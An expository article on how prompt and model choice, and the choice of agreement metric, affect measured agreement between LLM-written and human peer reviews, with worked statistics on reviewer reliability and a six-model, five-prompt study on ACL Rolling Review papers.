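# How the choice of prompt and model changes the agreement between LLM and human peer reviews

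## How an LLM reviews a paper and how its agreement with humans is measured

In peer review, researchers judge each other's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a review with scores when given a paper and instructions. To test how closely these reviews match human ones, researchers run LLMs on papers that people have already reviewed. The results vary widely with the model and the instructions, and they also depend on how researchers define agreement. Researchers use at least six measures of agreement, and an LLM that ranks first on one can rank last on another.

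### What human reviewers produce

Most of the evidence comes from machine learning and language technology, where conferences are the main place to publish and some make their reviews public. The International Conference on Learning Representations reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 edition, about four for each of the 19,525 valid submissions (ICLR, 2026). It accepted 5,355 of those submissions, or 27.4%.

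Reviewers first work alone. ICLR asks each of them to summarise the paper's claimed contributions, list its strong and weak points, recommend acceptance or rejection with one or two key reasons, and ask the authors questions. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has its reviewers assess quality, clarity, significance and originality. Reviewers also score the paper. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the review system shared by the main language-technology conferences, asks for an overall score from 1 to 5 for whether such a conference should accept the paper.

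After the reviews are in, the authors reply to them (the "rebuttal"), reviewers may change their scores, and an area chair, a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, weighs the result. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, a complete process means three reviews and one meta-review, in which the area chair summarizes the reviews. NeurIPS tells reviewers that consensus is valuable but not mandatory, and leaves the initial decision to the area chairs. Two papers with the same average score can therefore receive different decisions.

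A study of LLM reviews has some choice about which human score to compare the LLM's with. Studies usually use the mean of the human overall scores, partly because reviewers of the same paper often disagree and averaging smooths that out. But the mean can change after the rebuttal, and an LLM that reads only the paper has seen none of the discussion behind the later scores. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) analysed ICLR scores from both before and after the rebuttal. During the discussion period for its 2026 edition, ICLR reset every score to its pre-rebuttal state after someone scraped and released the identities of authors and reviewers, so "final" scores from that edition are not quite equivalent to those from the previous one.

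The scales differ as well. A 5 at ARR marks a candidate for an award, while on NeurIPS's six-point competition-track scale it means "Accept". In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) had LLMs score ICLR papers on a 1-to-10 scale, where a 5 means "borderline reject". Conferences also change their scales between years. NeurIPS moved to a 1-to-6 scale in 2025, as Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRAIB*. An average error of half a point is therefore more serious on some scales than on others.

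### From PDF to score

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, write the production of an LLM review as a function:

review = f(model, prompt, paper)

This is a good way to think about it, as long as one remembers how much sits inside each term.

In these studies, the LLM gets text that another program has extracted from the paper's PDF, and the extraction loses some of the content. Hatzel and colleagues used optical character recognition to convert each PDF to Markdown, a simple markup format for plain text. This kept the tables but only the captions of the figures, so the LLM reviewed the papers without their plots. Żurawicki and colleagues also converted pages to Markdown and cut each document at 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), which mostly removes the later parts of appendices. Qin and colleagues used GROBID, a tool that splits a paper into title,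 abstract, body, formulas and tables, and they warn that the extraction can affect the mathematics a model receives.

The prompt is the set of instructions given to the LLM with the paper's text. The simplest one that Hatzel and colleagues tried contains only an instruction to review the paper, the names of the scores to return, and the output format. Longer prompts add a role ("senior expert reviewer"), criteria, an acceptance rate, or a description of what each score means. Some wording that looks minor also matters. One of their prompts explicitly allows half points, as ARR does for human reviewers, while another requires a single integer. An LLM following the second prompt cannot return a 2.5 even if the human reviewers did.

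The model then writes its review one token at a time, drawing each token at random from a set of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Hatzel and colleagues ran their models at 1.0, which allows considerable variety, and Qin and colleagues requested 0.1, which allows little. Qin and colleagues also set "top-p" to 0.95, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together carry 95% of the probability. Because the draws are random, f returns a sample from a distribution of possible reviews, and the same model with the same prompt can give the same paper a 3 on one run and a 2 on another.

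Finally, a program has to find the score in the output. Hatzel and colleagues asked for JSON, a structured format that software can read directly. Models do not always follow the requested format. Żurawicki and colleagues dropped around 1% of reviews because they could not extract scores from them, as the models had made up their own sections and scores.

A *configuration* is everything that determines how an LLM produces a review: the model, the prompt, the form of the paper text, the output format and the sampling settings. An agreement figure describes a whole configuration, so "GPT-5 agrees with human reviewers" is shorthand for a claim about GPT-5 with a particular prompt, text form, output format and settings.

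### Level, distance and order

Suppose a configuration has scored N papers. Write Aᵢ for the LLM's score of paper i and Hᵢ for the mean of its human scores. The simplest question is whether the LLM is too kind or too harsh overall:

bias = (1/N) Σ (Aᵢ − Hᵢ)

A positive bias means the LLM is more lenient than the humans. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a bias of zero is compatible with large errors on every single paper. To stop the cancelling, one can drop the signs, which gives the mean absolute error (MAE), or square the errors, which gives the root mean squared error (RMSE):

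MAE = (1/N) Σ |Aᵢ − Hᵢ|

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (Aᵢ − Hᵢ)² ]

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are both measured in points on the rating scale, and lower is better. RMSE gives large errors more weight because it squares them, so one error of four points counts as much as sixteen errors of one point.

A conference with a fixed number of places may care less about the level of the scores than about which papers come out on top. Pearson's r measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of scores. With Ā and H̄ for the averages over all papers,

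r = Σ (Aᵢ − Ā)(Hᵢ − H̄) / √[ Σ (Aᵢ − Ā)² · Σ (Hᵢ − H̄)² ]

It runs from −1 to 1, and adding a constant to every LLM score leaves it unchanged. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the papers matters. If no two papers tie, it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the rank the LLM gave paper i and the rank the humans gave it.

Qin and colleagues distinguish correlation from agreement, following Bland and Altman, who made the same point in 1986 about competing methods of clinical measurement. For example, readings from a thermometer that is always two degrees too high correlate perfectly with those from a correct one but never match them.

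### Five papers, three configurations

A small example shows how much the measures can differ. The mean human scores for five papers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Configuration A gives every paper a 5. Configuration B ranks the papers in the same order as the humans but scores each one two points too high. Configuration C matches the human means on the three middle papers but swaps the scores of the best and worst.

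| Configuration | Scores | Bias | MAE | RMSE | Exact matches | r and ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.41 | 1 of 5 | undefined |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | +2 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| C | 7, 4, 5, 6, 3 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.53 | 3 of 5 | −0.6 |

A has the best MAE, B has the best correlation, and C has the largest share of exact matches, although C would rank the worst paper first. Bias does not distinguish A from C. The runner-up differs between MAE and RMSE because RMSE penalizes C's two four-point errors much more heavily. The claim that a configuration "agrees best with human reviewers" could therefore be true of any of the three, and it is of little use to a reader who does not know the measure.

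The share of exact matches is the least useful of these measures in practice. Across ten prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qin and colleagues found exact matches on only 4% to 9% of papers. Matches were rare largely because the LLM had to answer in whole numbers, and the mean of three to five human scores is often not a whole number.

### Why a constant score looks good

Configuration A gives every paper a 5, the average human score, regardless of its content. Its error on each paper is therefore the distance between that paper's human score and the average, which is usually small because human scores cluster around the average.

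One can say exactly how hard it is to beat. Let s_A and s_H be the standard deviations (the typical spread) of the LLM's scores and the human means. Then

RMSE² = bias² + s_A² + s_H² − 2 · r · s_A · s_H

A constant prediction equal to the average human score has no bias and no spread, so its RMSE is s_H. If an LLM also has no bias and its scores vary as much as the humans' do, its mean squared error is 2 · s_H² · (1 − r), which is smaller than the constant's only if r is above 0.5. That threshold is demanding, given that the highest rank correlation in Qin and colleagues' ten prompt conditions was 0.423.

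An LLM with a weaker correlation can still have a lower RMSE than the constant if it keeps its scores close to the middle. The best possible spread for its scores is r · s_H, which gives an RMSE of s_H · √(1 − r²). With r = 0.4, this is about 0.92 · s_H, so an LLM with real information about which papers are better, and with ideally scaled scores, would improve on the constant by only about 8%.

A constant score can achieve a low MAE on real reviews too. Hatzel and colleagues compared six LLMs with human reviewers on 984 ARR submissions and added a baseline that gives every paper 2.5, the average human score rounded to the nearest half point. The baseline had an MAE of 0.68. The lowest MAE for any LLM on the full set was 0.65, and every model did worse than the baseline when its results were averaged over five prompts. On the rejected papers alone, the baseline had an MAE of 0.53 and beat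 the models even when they used the prompts whose scores correlated best with human scores. The comparison is a little unfair, because choosing 2.5 requires knowing the human scores, but it shows that an MAE of 0.65 is only slightly better than a constant score achieves.

The problem also affects studies that compare accept and reject decisions. ICLR decided on 13,763 submissions in 2026 and rejected 8,408 of them, so a program that rejected everything would have matched 61% of the decisions.

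Correlation is the obvious check, because giving every paper the same score doesn't rank them. The formula for r then becomes zero divided by zero, so Hatzel and colleagues leave the correlation cell blank for their constant baseline.

### Measures that use the individual human scores

Everything so far treats the human mean as a single target. But the mean of several reviewers is steadier than any one of them, so it is misleading to set an LLM's distance from the mean beside the distance between two humans. Qin and colleagues put both on the same footing. For each paper they average the gap between the LLM and each human in turn, and separately the gap between every pair of humans. With hᵢⱼ for the score of reviewer j on paper i:

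LLM–human gap = average over papers of [ average over j of |Aᵢ − hᵢⱼ| ]

human–human gap = average over papers of [ average over pairs j, k of |hᵢⱼ − hᵢₖ| ]

For DeepSeek-V3.2 with a basic review form as its prompt, the LLM–human gap on the overall rating was 1.831 points and the human–human gap was 1.397, a ratio of 1.31. The MAE against the human mean was 1.577. Dividing that by 1.397 instead would give 1.13, which would make the LLM look nearly as close to the humans as they were to each other.

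A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that the LLM reviews well either. If two reviewers give a paper 3 and 7, they are four points apart, but a safe middle score of 5 is only two points from each. Reviewers also rate their own confidence, and for those ratings the same configuration had a ratio of 0.78, so the LLM was closer to the humans than they were to each other. Yet its rank correlation with them was 0.008, which is almost zero. We would expect this if the LLM's scores hardly varied, and Żurawicki and colleagues did find low variance in the confidence scores of the models they tested.

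Krippendorff's α goes further and corrects for chance. Take all pairs of scores that different raters gave to the same paper and work out their average disagreement. Then do the same for pairs drawn from the whole pool of scores, regardless of paper. α is 1 minus the first number divided by the second:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and negative values are worse than chance. The number of reviewers may vary from paper to paper. Researchers must choose how to measure the distance between two scores. Żurawicki and colleagues use an ordinal version, in which two scores lie further apart the more ratings in the data fall between them. With squared distances and the human mean as the other rater, the five-paper example gives 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.44 for C. A's 0.1 comes from the tiny sample and would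 shrink towards 0 with more papers. B has the highest value, but its generous scoring lowers that value by more than half of the possible 1, while r and ρ are unaffected by generosity.

Żurawicki and colleagues compute α twice, once for the human reviewers alone and once with the LLM added to the panel. If α falls, the LLM agrees with the humans less than they agree with each other. When they added DeepSeek-V3 to the ICLR 2021 panels, α dropped from 0.367 to 0.122, which they attribute to the model giving almost every paper an 8. α therefore penalizes near-constant scoring here, which MAE does not always do.

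Hatzel and colleagues use a more lenient measure, *best-match r*. For each paper, they take the human score closest to the LLM's, and then compute Pearson's r between the LLM's scores and these closest human scores. This is reasonable because when experts disagree, an LLM that agrees with one of them has not obviously made a mistake. But since the LLM's score determines which human score it is compared with, best-match r can be high even if the LLM scores papers at random. Suppose every paper in a set has one human score of 2 and one of 4. The human means are all 3, so they don't rank the papers. An LLM that chose between 2 and 4 at random would still match a human score every time and get a best-match r of 1.

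Real data are less extreme, but the size of the advantage depends on how many human scores there are to choose from. In Hatzel and colleagues' data, accepted papers have 2.0 reviews on average and rejected papers just over 1.1. For most rejected papers, best-match r is therefore the same as ordinary r, while for many accepted papers there are several human scores to choose from. This may explain part of any difference in agreement between the two groups.

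To compare the text of reviews, which none of these measures covers, researchers use recall, the share of the strengths or weaknesses named by human reviewers that also appear in the LLM's review. Because two people rarely phrase a criticism the same way, a second LLM, the *LLM judge*, usually decides whether two points match. Recall and score agreement can differ completely. For example, an LLM and a human reviewer may both give a paper a 2, but the LLM criticized the writing while the human found an error in the main experiment.

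## How far human reviewers agree with each other

Human reviewers of the same paper agree only weakly, and an LLM's agreement with them has to be judged against that baseline. Published figures for human agreement range from 0.14 to 0.73, mostly because some compare two single reviewers and others compare averages of several.

### Two reviewers of the same paper

The direct way to measure agreement is to correlate the scores of every pair of reviewers who scored the same paper. Hatzel and colleagues found a Pearson's r of 0.264 for overall scores at ARR. For ICLR 2026, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found 0.180 across 112,180 pairs and 0.137 in a random sample of 60 papers. These ICLR 2026 scores date from before the rebuttal, and reviewers often move closer together afterwards. This may partly explain the higher correlation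 of 0.361 for ICLR 2023, which *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites from Zahorodnii and colleagues. At ICLR 2023, agreement rose with reviewers' stated confidence, from 0.24 at confidence 2 to 0.49 at confidence 5. Machine learning is not unusual in its level of agreement, since *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* also cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal review that put mean reliability at 0.34.

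*DeepInstructor* (2026) compares the scores of 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviewers, who in effect choose among even-numbered scores. About 34% of pairs gave the same score, 46% differed by two points and 20% by four or more. On just over half of the papers, the highest and lowest scores were at least four points apart.

Żurawicki and colleagues report a Krippendorff's α of 0.34 for ICLR and 0.24 for NeurIPS. Both are far below 0.667, a common threshold for reliable ratings. Half of the papers in the NeurIPS sample were rejected, which is odd because NeurIPS publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors opt in, and few do.

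At ARR, r was 0.408 for rejected papers and 0.210 for accepted ones. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that reviewers agree more easily that a paper is poor than that it is good. They may be right, but only 26 rejected papers in their data had more than one review, so a rough 95% confidence interval for 0.408 runs from 0.02 to 0.69, which includes 0.210.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS tested how much reviewer disagreement affects decisions, which correlations don't show, by having two committees independently review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021.

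Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) ran the second experiment as organisers of the conference and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They picked 10% of submissions at random, assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each, and split these people at random between two copies of the paper. The committees didn't know about the experiment, but the papers' authors did and had to answer each set of reviews separately. After early withdrawals and rule violations, 882 papers remained.

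The committees disagreed about acceptance on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. The 23.0% is low partly because both committees rejected many of the same papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with about 77% if decisions were random. The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks and other highlights, and only three were on both lists.

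Many of the disagreements were mild. When the organisers asked the chairs involved, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed, so not all of the disagreement was a matter of taste. Authors may also have added to the disagreement, because for 50 papers they responded only to the reviews of the copy with the higher scores.

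The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. Discussion may therefore increase agreement among a paper's reviewers without much increasing their agreement with a second committee.

The 2014 results were similar. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), written by that edition's organisers, reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers and that about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. This last number is uncertain because the experiment had so few accepted papers. The paper estimates that a second committee would also accept between 38% and a little over 60% of the accepted papers.

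Cortes and Lawrence also split each score into three parts: what all reviewers of the paper share, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's own opinion of this paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so half of the variance not due to strictness is personal opinion. When they looked up citations seven years later, they found no detectable relation to scores among accepted papers (r = 0.05) and a weak one among rejected papers (r = 0.22). They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. They also warn against treating consistency as the goal, since two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists would agree perfectly.

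### Putting the figures on one scale

The committee correlations of 0.55 and 0.575 look much better than 0.264, but they compare averages, and averaging removes noise. A simple model makes the figures comparable. Write reviewer j's score of paper i as

hᵢⱼ = tᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where tᵢ is what reviewers of the paper have in common (the average score that a very large panel would give) and eᵢⱼ is everything particular to this reviewer. If the e's are unrelated to t and to each other and all have the same variance, the correlation between two single reviewers is

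r = var(t) / [var(t) + var(e)]

Averaging k reviewers leaves t alone and divides the variance of e by k. The reliability of the average, which is the correlation one would expect between the averages of two such panels, is therefore

R = var(t) / [var(t) + var(e)/k] = k · r / [1 + (k − 1) · r]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. It also works backwards, from averages to single reviewers. The table uses this reverse calculation, which assumes three reviewers per NeurIPS committee and four per ICLR paper.

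| Reviews | Reported figure | What it describes | Implied r between single reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARR, 2024–2025 | 0.264 | Two reviewers | 0.26 |
| ICLR 2026, before rebuttal | 0.180 | Two reviewers | 0.18 |
| ICLR 2023 | 0.361 | Two reviewers | 0.36 |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 0.55 | Averages of two committees | 0.29 |
| NeurIPS 2021, before discussion | 0.575 | Averages of two committees | 0.31 |
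| ICLR 2024, by research area | 0.60–0.73 | Reliability of the average | 0.27–0.40 |

The last row comes from Qin and colleagues, who calculated the reliability of mean scores in the 12 research areas with at least 200 papers. It was lowest for societal and ethical questions (0.601) and highest for generative models (0.725). Most of the figures in the table correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.3 between single reviewers.

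The variance split for 2014 does not fit the observed agreement between committees as well. If half of the variance is shared, two single reviewers should correlate at 0.50, and averages of three at 0.75. Cortes and Lawrence compare the 0.50 with the 0.55 they observed between committees and call the two consistent, but the 0.50 applies to single reviewers. One possible reason for the gap between 0.75 and 0.55 is that reviewers on one committee can influence each other, which would make their opinions look more widely shared than they are.

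### The ceiling on agreement

Noise in the human scores lowers an LLM's correlation with them however well the LLM reviews. Imagine a perfect judge who gives every paper exactly tᵢ. The judge's correlation with the average of k reviewers is √R. At ARR, with r = 0.264 and two reviewers,

R = 2 · 0.264 / 1.264 ≈ 0.42, and √R ≈ 0.65

A judge whose scores perfectly matched what reviewers have in common would correlate at only about 0.65 with the average of two reviewers, and at √0.264 ≈ 0.51 with a single reviewer. By the same reasoning, an LLM that correlates at 0.40 with the average of two reviewers would correlate at about 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62 with what reviewers have in common.

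Disagreement among reviewers also limits how low the mean absolute error (MAE) can go. Two reviewers of an ICLR 2024 paper were 1.397 points apart on average. If reviewers' individual errors follow a bell curve, a perfect judge would still miss the mean of four reviewers by about half a point on average. Bias has no such limit, because these errors cancel out over many papers.

The ceiling depends on several assumptions:

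- **Independent errors.** If reviewers share a prejudice, such as a liking for fashionable topics, it counts as part of t. The perfect judge is perfect at predicting reviewers, which may differ from judging papers well.
- **Equal noise.** The confidence figures from ICLR 2023 suggest that some reviewers are much noisier than others.
- **Two reviews per paper.** This is about right for accepted ARR papers, but most rejected ones in the data have a single review, so the ceiling for the full set is somewhere between 0.51 and 0.65.
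- **An LLM that has not seen the reviews.** One that met them in training could reproduce even the reviewers' individual quirks and exceed the ceiling.

The ceiling also doesn't apply to best-match r, which uses the human score closest to the LLM's. The 0.264 figure is an estimate from a limited sample.

Human noise alone does not explain the low LLM correlations. For ICLR 2024, the reliabilities in the table imply a ceiling of 0.78 to 0.85 on these correlations. Qin and colleagues trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to predict mean human scores, and its predictions correlated with those scores at r = 0.614 on papers held out of training. Its rank correlation was 0.607, compared with 0.423 for the best of their ten LLM prompts. The papers' text evidently contains much information about human scores that the prompted LLM did not use.

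### Why "as good as human agreement" can mislead

A middling score can be closer to each human reviewer's score than the reviewers' scores are to each other. In the model above, if single human scores have variance s², the average squared gap between two reviewers is 2s²(1 − r). A constant score equal to the overall average has an average squared gap of s² from each reviewer, which is smaller whenever r is below 0.5, as it is for every single-reviewer figure in the table. With ARR's 0.264, the constant's root-mean-square gap from a given reviewer would be about 18% smaller than a second reviewer's.

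Correlations can mislead in a similar way. Studies often correlate an LLM's scores with the mean human score but use the correlation between two single humans as the baseline. A mean is easier to correlate with than a single score. Under the model above, a new human reviewer would correlate with the mean of two others at √0.264 · √0.42 ≈ 0.33. An LLM that correlated with that mean at 0.30 would seem to beat the human baseline of 0.264 while doing worse than an extra human reviewer.

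Comparing each reviewer with the mean human score can also overstate how well humans agree, because the mean includes the reviewer's own score. If two reviewers give a paper 2 and 3, they are a full point apart, but each is only half a point from their mean of 2.5. An LLM's score isn't part of that mean, so its distance from the mean isn't reduced in the same way.

The ARR study probably included each reviewer's own score in the mean and counted papers with one review as perfect agreement. It gives the humans an MAE of 0.25, with 0.30 on accepted papers and 0.04 on rejected ones. Hatzel and colleagues describe the human figure as a comparison with "all other humans" and say that the figure for rejected papers rests on the 26 with several reviews. An MAE of 0.04 would then mean that almost every pair of reviewers gave identical scores, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.408.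 But there are about 330 rejected papers. If the reviewers of the 26 were typically 0.5 points from their mean and every other paper counted as zero, the average over all the rejected papers would be about 0.04.

If this is right, 0.25 is far too low. For accepted papers with two reviews each, 0.30 would mean a real gap of 0.60 between the reviewers, and any papers with one review would push the true gap higher. The lowest LLM error on the full set, 0.65, therefore looks worse beside 0.25 than it should. A fair comparison would leave out one reviewer at a time and measure both that person and the LLM against the remaining reviewers. Comparing both the LLM and the human reviewers with single reviewers, as Qin and colleagues did, also works.

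### Human reviews written by LLMs

LLMs wrote part or all of some recent "human" reviews. Baumann and colleagues analysed 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, of which detection software had flagged 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but this one has some independent support, having flagged 50 of the 58 reviews that authors had alleged were AI-written. The correlation of 0.180 seems to include the flagged reviews, since 19,490 papers with just under four reviews each would give about the 112,180 pairs used to calculate it.

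AI-written reviews among the reference reviews may have little effect on the human baseline, but they could greatly raise an LLM's apparent agreement with "humans". In the 60-paper sample, the human reviews correlated at 0.14 with each other and 0.15 with reviews by two LLMs, while the two LLMs correlated at 0.49 with each other. If 21% of the reference reviews correlate with other reviews as those two LLMs' reviews do, only about 4% of pairs consist of two AI reviews, and the human baseline rises from 0.14 to perhaps 0.15. But an LLM under test is compared with an AI review 21% of the time, so its correlation rises from 0.15 to about 0.22. It could therefore exceed the human baseline without agreeing any better with people. This rough arithmetic ignores differences in strictness and any AI reviews already in the sample.

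The flagged reviews also seem to be less informative about decisions. On papers with at least two reviews of each kind, Baumann and colleagues tested how often a random accepted paper would score higher than a random rejected one. It did so 80% of the time using the average human score and 75% using the average AI score.

Restricting a study to reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would avoid most of this. Żurawicki and colleagues considered it but kept papers from 2021 to 2025, because they wanted their benchmark to reflect recent changes in reviewing. A drawback of older papers is that their reviews have been public for years, so an LLM is more likely to have seen them in training.

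## A study of six models and five prompts on 984 papers

Hatzel and colleagues tested the same five prompts on six models, using the same 984 ARR submissions, to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. Going from the average prompt to the best one raised a model's best-match r by 0.11 on average, which is as large as the gap between the best and worst models when each is averaged over all five prompts. Repeating an identical request also changed many individual scores but hardly changed the averages.

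The same study compares the content of the reviews and tests whether authors can raise LLM scores by editing their papers.

### The papers

About two thirds of the papers appeared at ACL 2025, a leading language-technology conference, and the rest count as rejected. Rejected papers are rare in this kind of research because ACL Rolling Review (ARR) releases reviews only if authors and reviewers donate them. *Resources*, from the ACL Rolling Review Data Collection, describes the 2025 release as the first to include non-accepted submissions, after a one-year grace period and with the authors' explicit consent. Hatzel and colleagues included every rejected paper that had a review and a sample of the accepted ones.

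The two groups differ in review cycle as well as quality. *ARR Data Collection Initiative 2025* (Lu, Dycke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the non-accepted papers come from the April and June 2024 cycles, while the ACL 2025 papers come from December 2024 and February 2025. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Changelog* lists major updates to the reviewer guidelines in October 2024 and improvements to the review forms in February 2025, so the human reviewers of the two groups did not all work from the same instructions.

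The label "rejected" is also imprecise. The release contains submissions that did not appear at EMNLP 2024, another large conference, and some of their authors may have withdrawn them or submitted them elsewhere.

The rejected papers are shorter as well. Their lengths are spread almost evenly between 4,000 and 9,000 words, while many accepted papers have around 7,500. An LLM could therefore partly tell the groups apart by length alone.

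### The models and the prompts

Qwen3.6-35B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 are proprietary models from OpenAI. Each model received the paper and the prompt in a single request, without tools or a multi-step procedure. Hatzel and colleagues ran the open models three times on each combination of paper and prompt and the proprietary models once, producing almost 69,000 reviews.

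They describe the five prompts as increasingly tailored to ARR. The table shows how the prompts differ in substance.

| Prompt | Role | Guidance on strictness | Meaning of an overall 3 | Half points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | None | Undefined | Not mentioned |
| Default | "Highly critical" senior ACL reviewer | Acceptance rate of 25–30%; be slightly conservative | Borderline/reject | Explicitly allowed |
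| AI-generated | Expert reviewer for a machine-learning conference | Be skeptical but constructive; don't be overly generous | Borderline | Forbidden |
| ACL | Expert ARR reviewer | Check claims against evidence; make every criticism specific | Borderline | Not mentioned |
| Senior ACL | Strict ARR reviewer with years as a senior area chair | As ACL, plus skeptical by default and conservative in scoring | Borderline | Not mentioned |

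An LLM wrote the AI-generated prompt, which asks for a summary, strengths, weaknesses, an analysis of soundness and novelty, and questions for the authors. The ACL prompt adapts that prompt to ARR's guidelines. For example, it tells the model to look for missing baselines, selective reporting of the best run, and conclusions that go beyond the results.

This design makes it hard to say which part of a prompt caused a change in scores. The default prompt differs from the simple one in its role, acceptance rate, score definitions and permission to use half points. The ACL and senior ACL prompts come closest to a controlled pair, but along with the persona, the senior prompt adds a section on scoring conservatively and a longer list of faults to penalize.

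None of the prompts uses ARR's own scale, not even those based on ARR's guidelines. On the ACL Rolling Review form, a 3 means that the paper could appear in Findings, a companion publication whose main criteria are soundness and reproducibility. A 2.5 is borderline for Findings, and a 4 is good enough for the main conference. Four of the prompts define a 3 as borderline. Suppose a human and an LLM both think a paper is on the edge of acceptance to Findings. The human should give it a 2.5, and the LLM, following its prompt, a 3. If the LLM takes "acceptance" to mean the main conference, the corresponding human score is 3.5. Either way, their scores differ by half a point even though they agree about the paper. The models' MAEs are mostly between 0.65 and 1.1, so this mismatch could account for a good part of the error.

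### Agreement by model and prompt

The next table gives the results on all 984 papers. Each model's "best" prompt is the one with the highest best-match r, so its MAE can be worse than the average.

| Model | MAE, average of prompts | MAE, best prompt | Best-match r, average of prompts | Best-match r, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.385 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.246 | 0.381 |
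| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.239 | 0.353 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.240 | 0.306 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.173 | 0.295 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.10 | 1.21 | 0.180 | 0.292 |
| Constant score of 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | – | – |

GPT-5.4's agreement with human reviews rose from 0.246 with an average prompt to 0.381 with its best one. Qwen3.6 scored 0.385 with its best prompt, so the two models are practically tied at their best. But a researcher who happened to give Qwen3.6 its best prompt and GPT-5.4 an average one would conclude that Qwen3.6 is a much better reviewer (0.385 against 0.246). If GPT-5.4 had its best prompt and Qwen3.6 an average one, GPT-5.4 would lead by 0.381 to 0.281.

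If anything, this comparison understates the effect of prompts, because it compares the best prompt with the average one but the best model with the worst. The gap between a model's best and worst prompts must be larger than the gap between its best prompt and the average.

The choice of model affects MAE more than the choice of prompt does, mostly because of Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3. The other four models average between 0.74 and 0.79, and among them the prompt matters more, since Hatzel and colleagues report that the same model's MAE differs by up to about 0.25 between prompts. Llama-3.3's scores differed from the human mean by 0.88 points on accepted papers and 1.52 on rejected ones, which suggests that it was far too generous to weak papers. The prompt that gave Llama-3.3 its best correlation made its MAE worse.

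The effect of the prompt is clearest for GPT-5.4-mini on accepted papers. Averaged over prompts, its MAE is 0.88, tied with Llama-3.3 for the worst of the six models. With its best prompt, its MAE falls to 0.58, second only to GPT-OSS at 0.55, and its best-match r rises from 0.095 to 0.278.

The gains look smaller compared with the constant score, which only GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4-mini beat on the full set, even with the best prompts. On accepted papers alone, all six models beat the constant's 0.75 with their best prompts. But accepted papers probably have higher human scores than the full set, which would make this constant easier to beat, so a constant of 3 would be a fairer baseline there.

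No prompt was best for every model, and no model had one prompt that was best for both accepted and rejected papers. With the best prompt for each group, GPT-OSS has an MAE of 0.55 on accepted papers and 0.55 on rejected papers. If the same prompt had been best for both groups, the MAE on all papers would also be 0.55, but it is 0.65. The other five models also have a higher MAE on all papers than a single best prompt would give. A real reviewing system couldn't achieve the lower errors on the separate groups, because it would have to choose a prompt before anyone knew whether the paper would be accepted.

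The simple prompt did very well, and Hatzel and colleagues suggest that sophisticated prompting may not help with this task. That is a reasonable conclusion from five prompts, but the four longer ones all mismatch ARR's scale in the same way, and a long prompt with the correct scale might have done better.

Mixing accepted and rejected papers also raises the figures for the full set. Qwen3.6's best-match r falls from 0.385 on the full set to 0.251 on accepted papers and 0.189 on rejected ones, even with a prompt chosen separately for each group. GPT-5.4's falls from 0.381 to 0.317 and 0.274. So some of the agreement on the full set probably comes from telling the two groups apart, which may be easier than ranking papers within either group. Length could be one clue to which group a paper belongs to.

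### The same request three times

Hatzel and colleagues also checked how often the four open models changed a paper's score when run three times with the same prompt. Averaged over models and prompts, 40.5% of papers received a different score in at least one of the three runs, and for 22.1% the highest and lowest scores were more than half a point apart. The running text of the paper gives slightly lower figures, 36.9% and 20%. The overall MAE and best-match r still varied little between runs, with standard deviations of around 0.02 for both.

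These results are compatible because the changes largely cancel out. Suppose a model tends to give a certain kind of paper a 3 two times out of three and a 4 otherwise. In every run, about a third of these papers get a 4, but not the same third. The average stays put while many authors see a different score. If a paper's absolute error varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, and the papers vary independently, the MAE over N papers varies with a standard deviation of

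s / √N

With s = 0.5 and N = 984, this is 0.016. We would therefore expect a small standard deviation between runs with this many papers, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how stable a single paper's score is.

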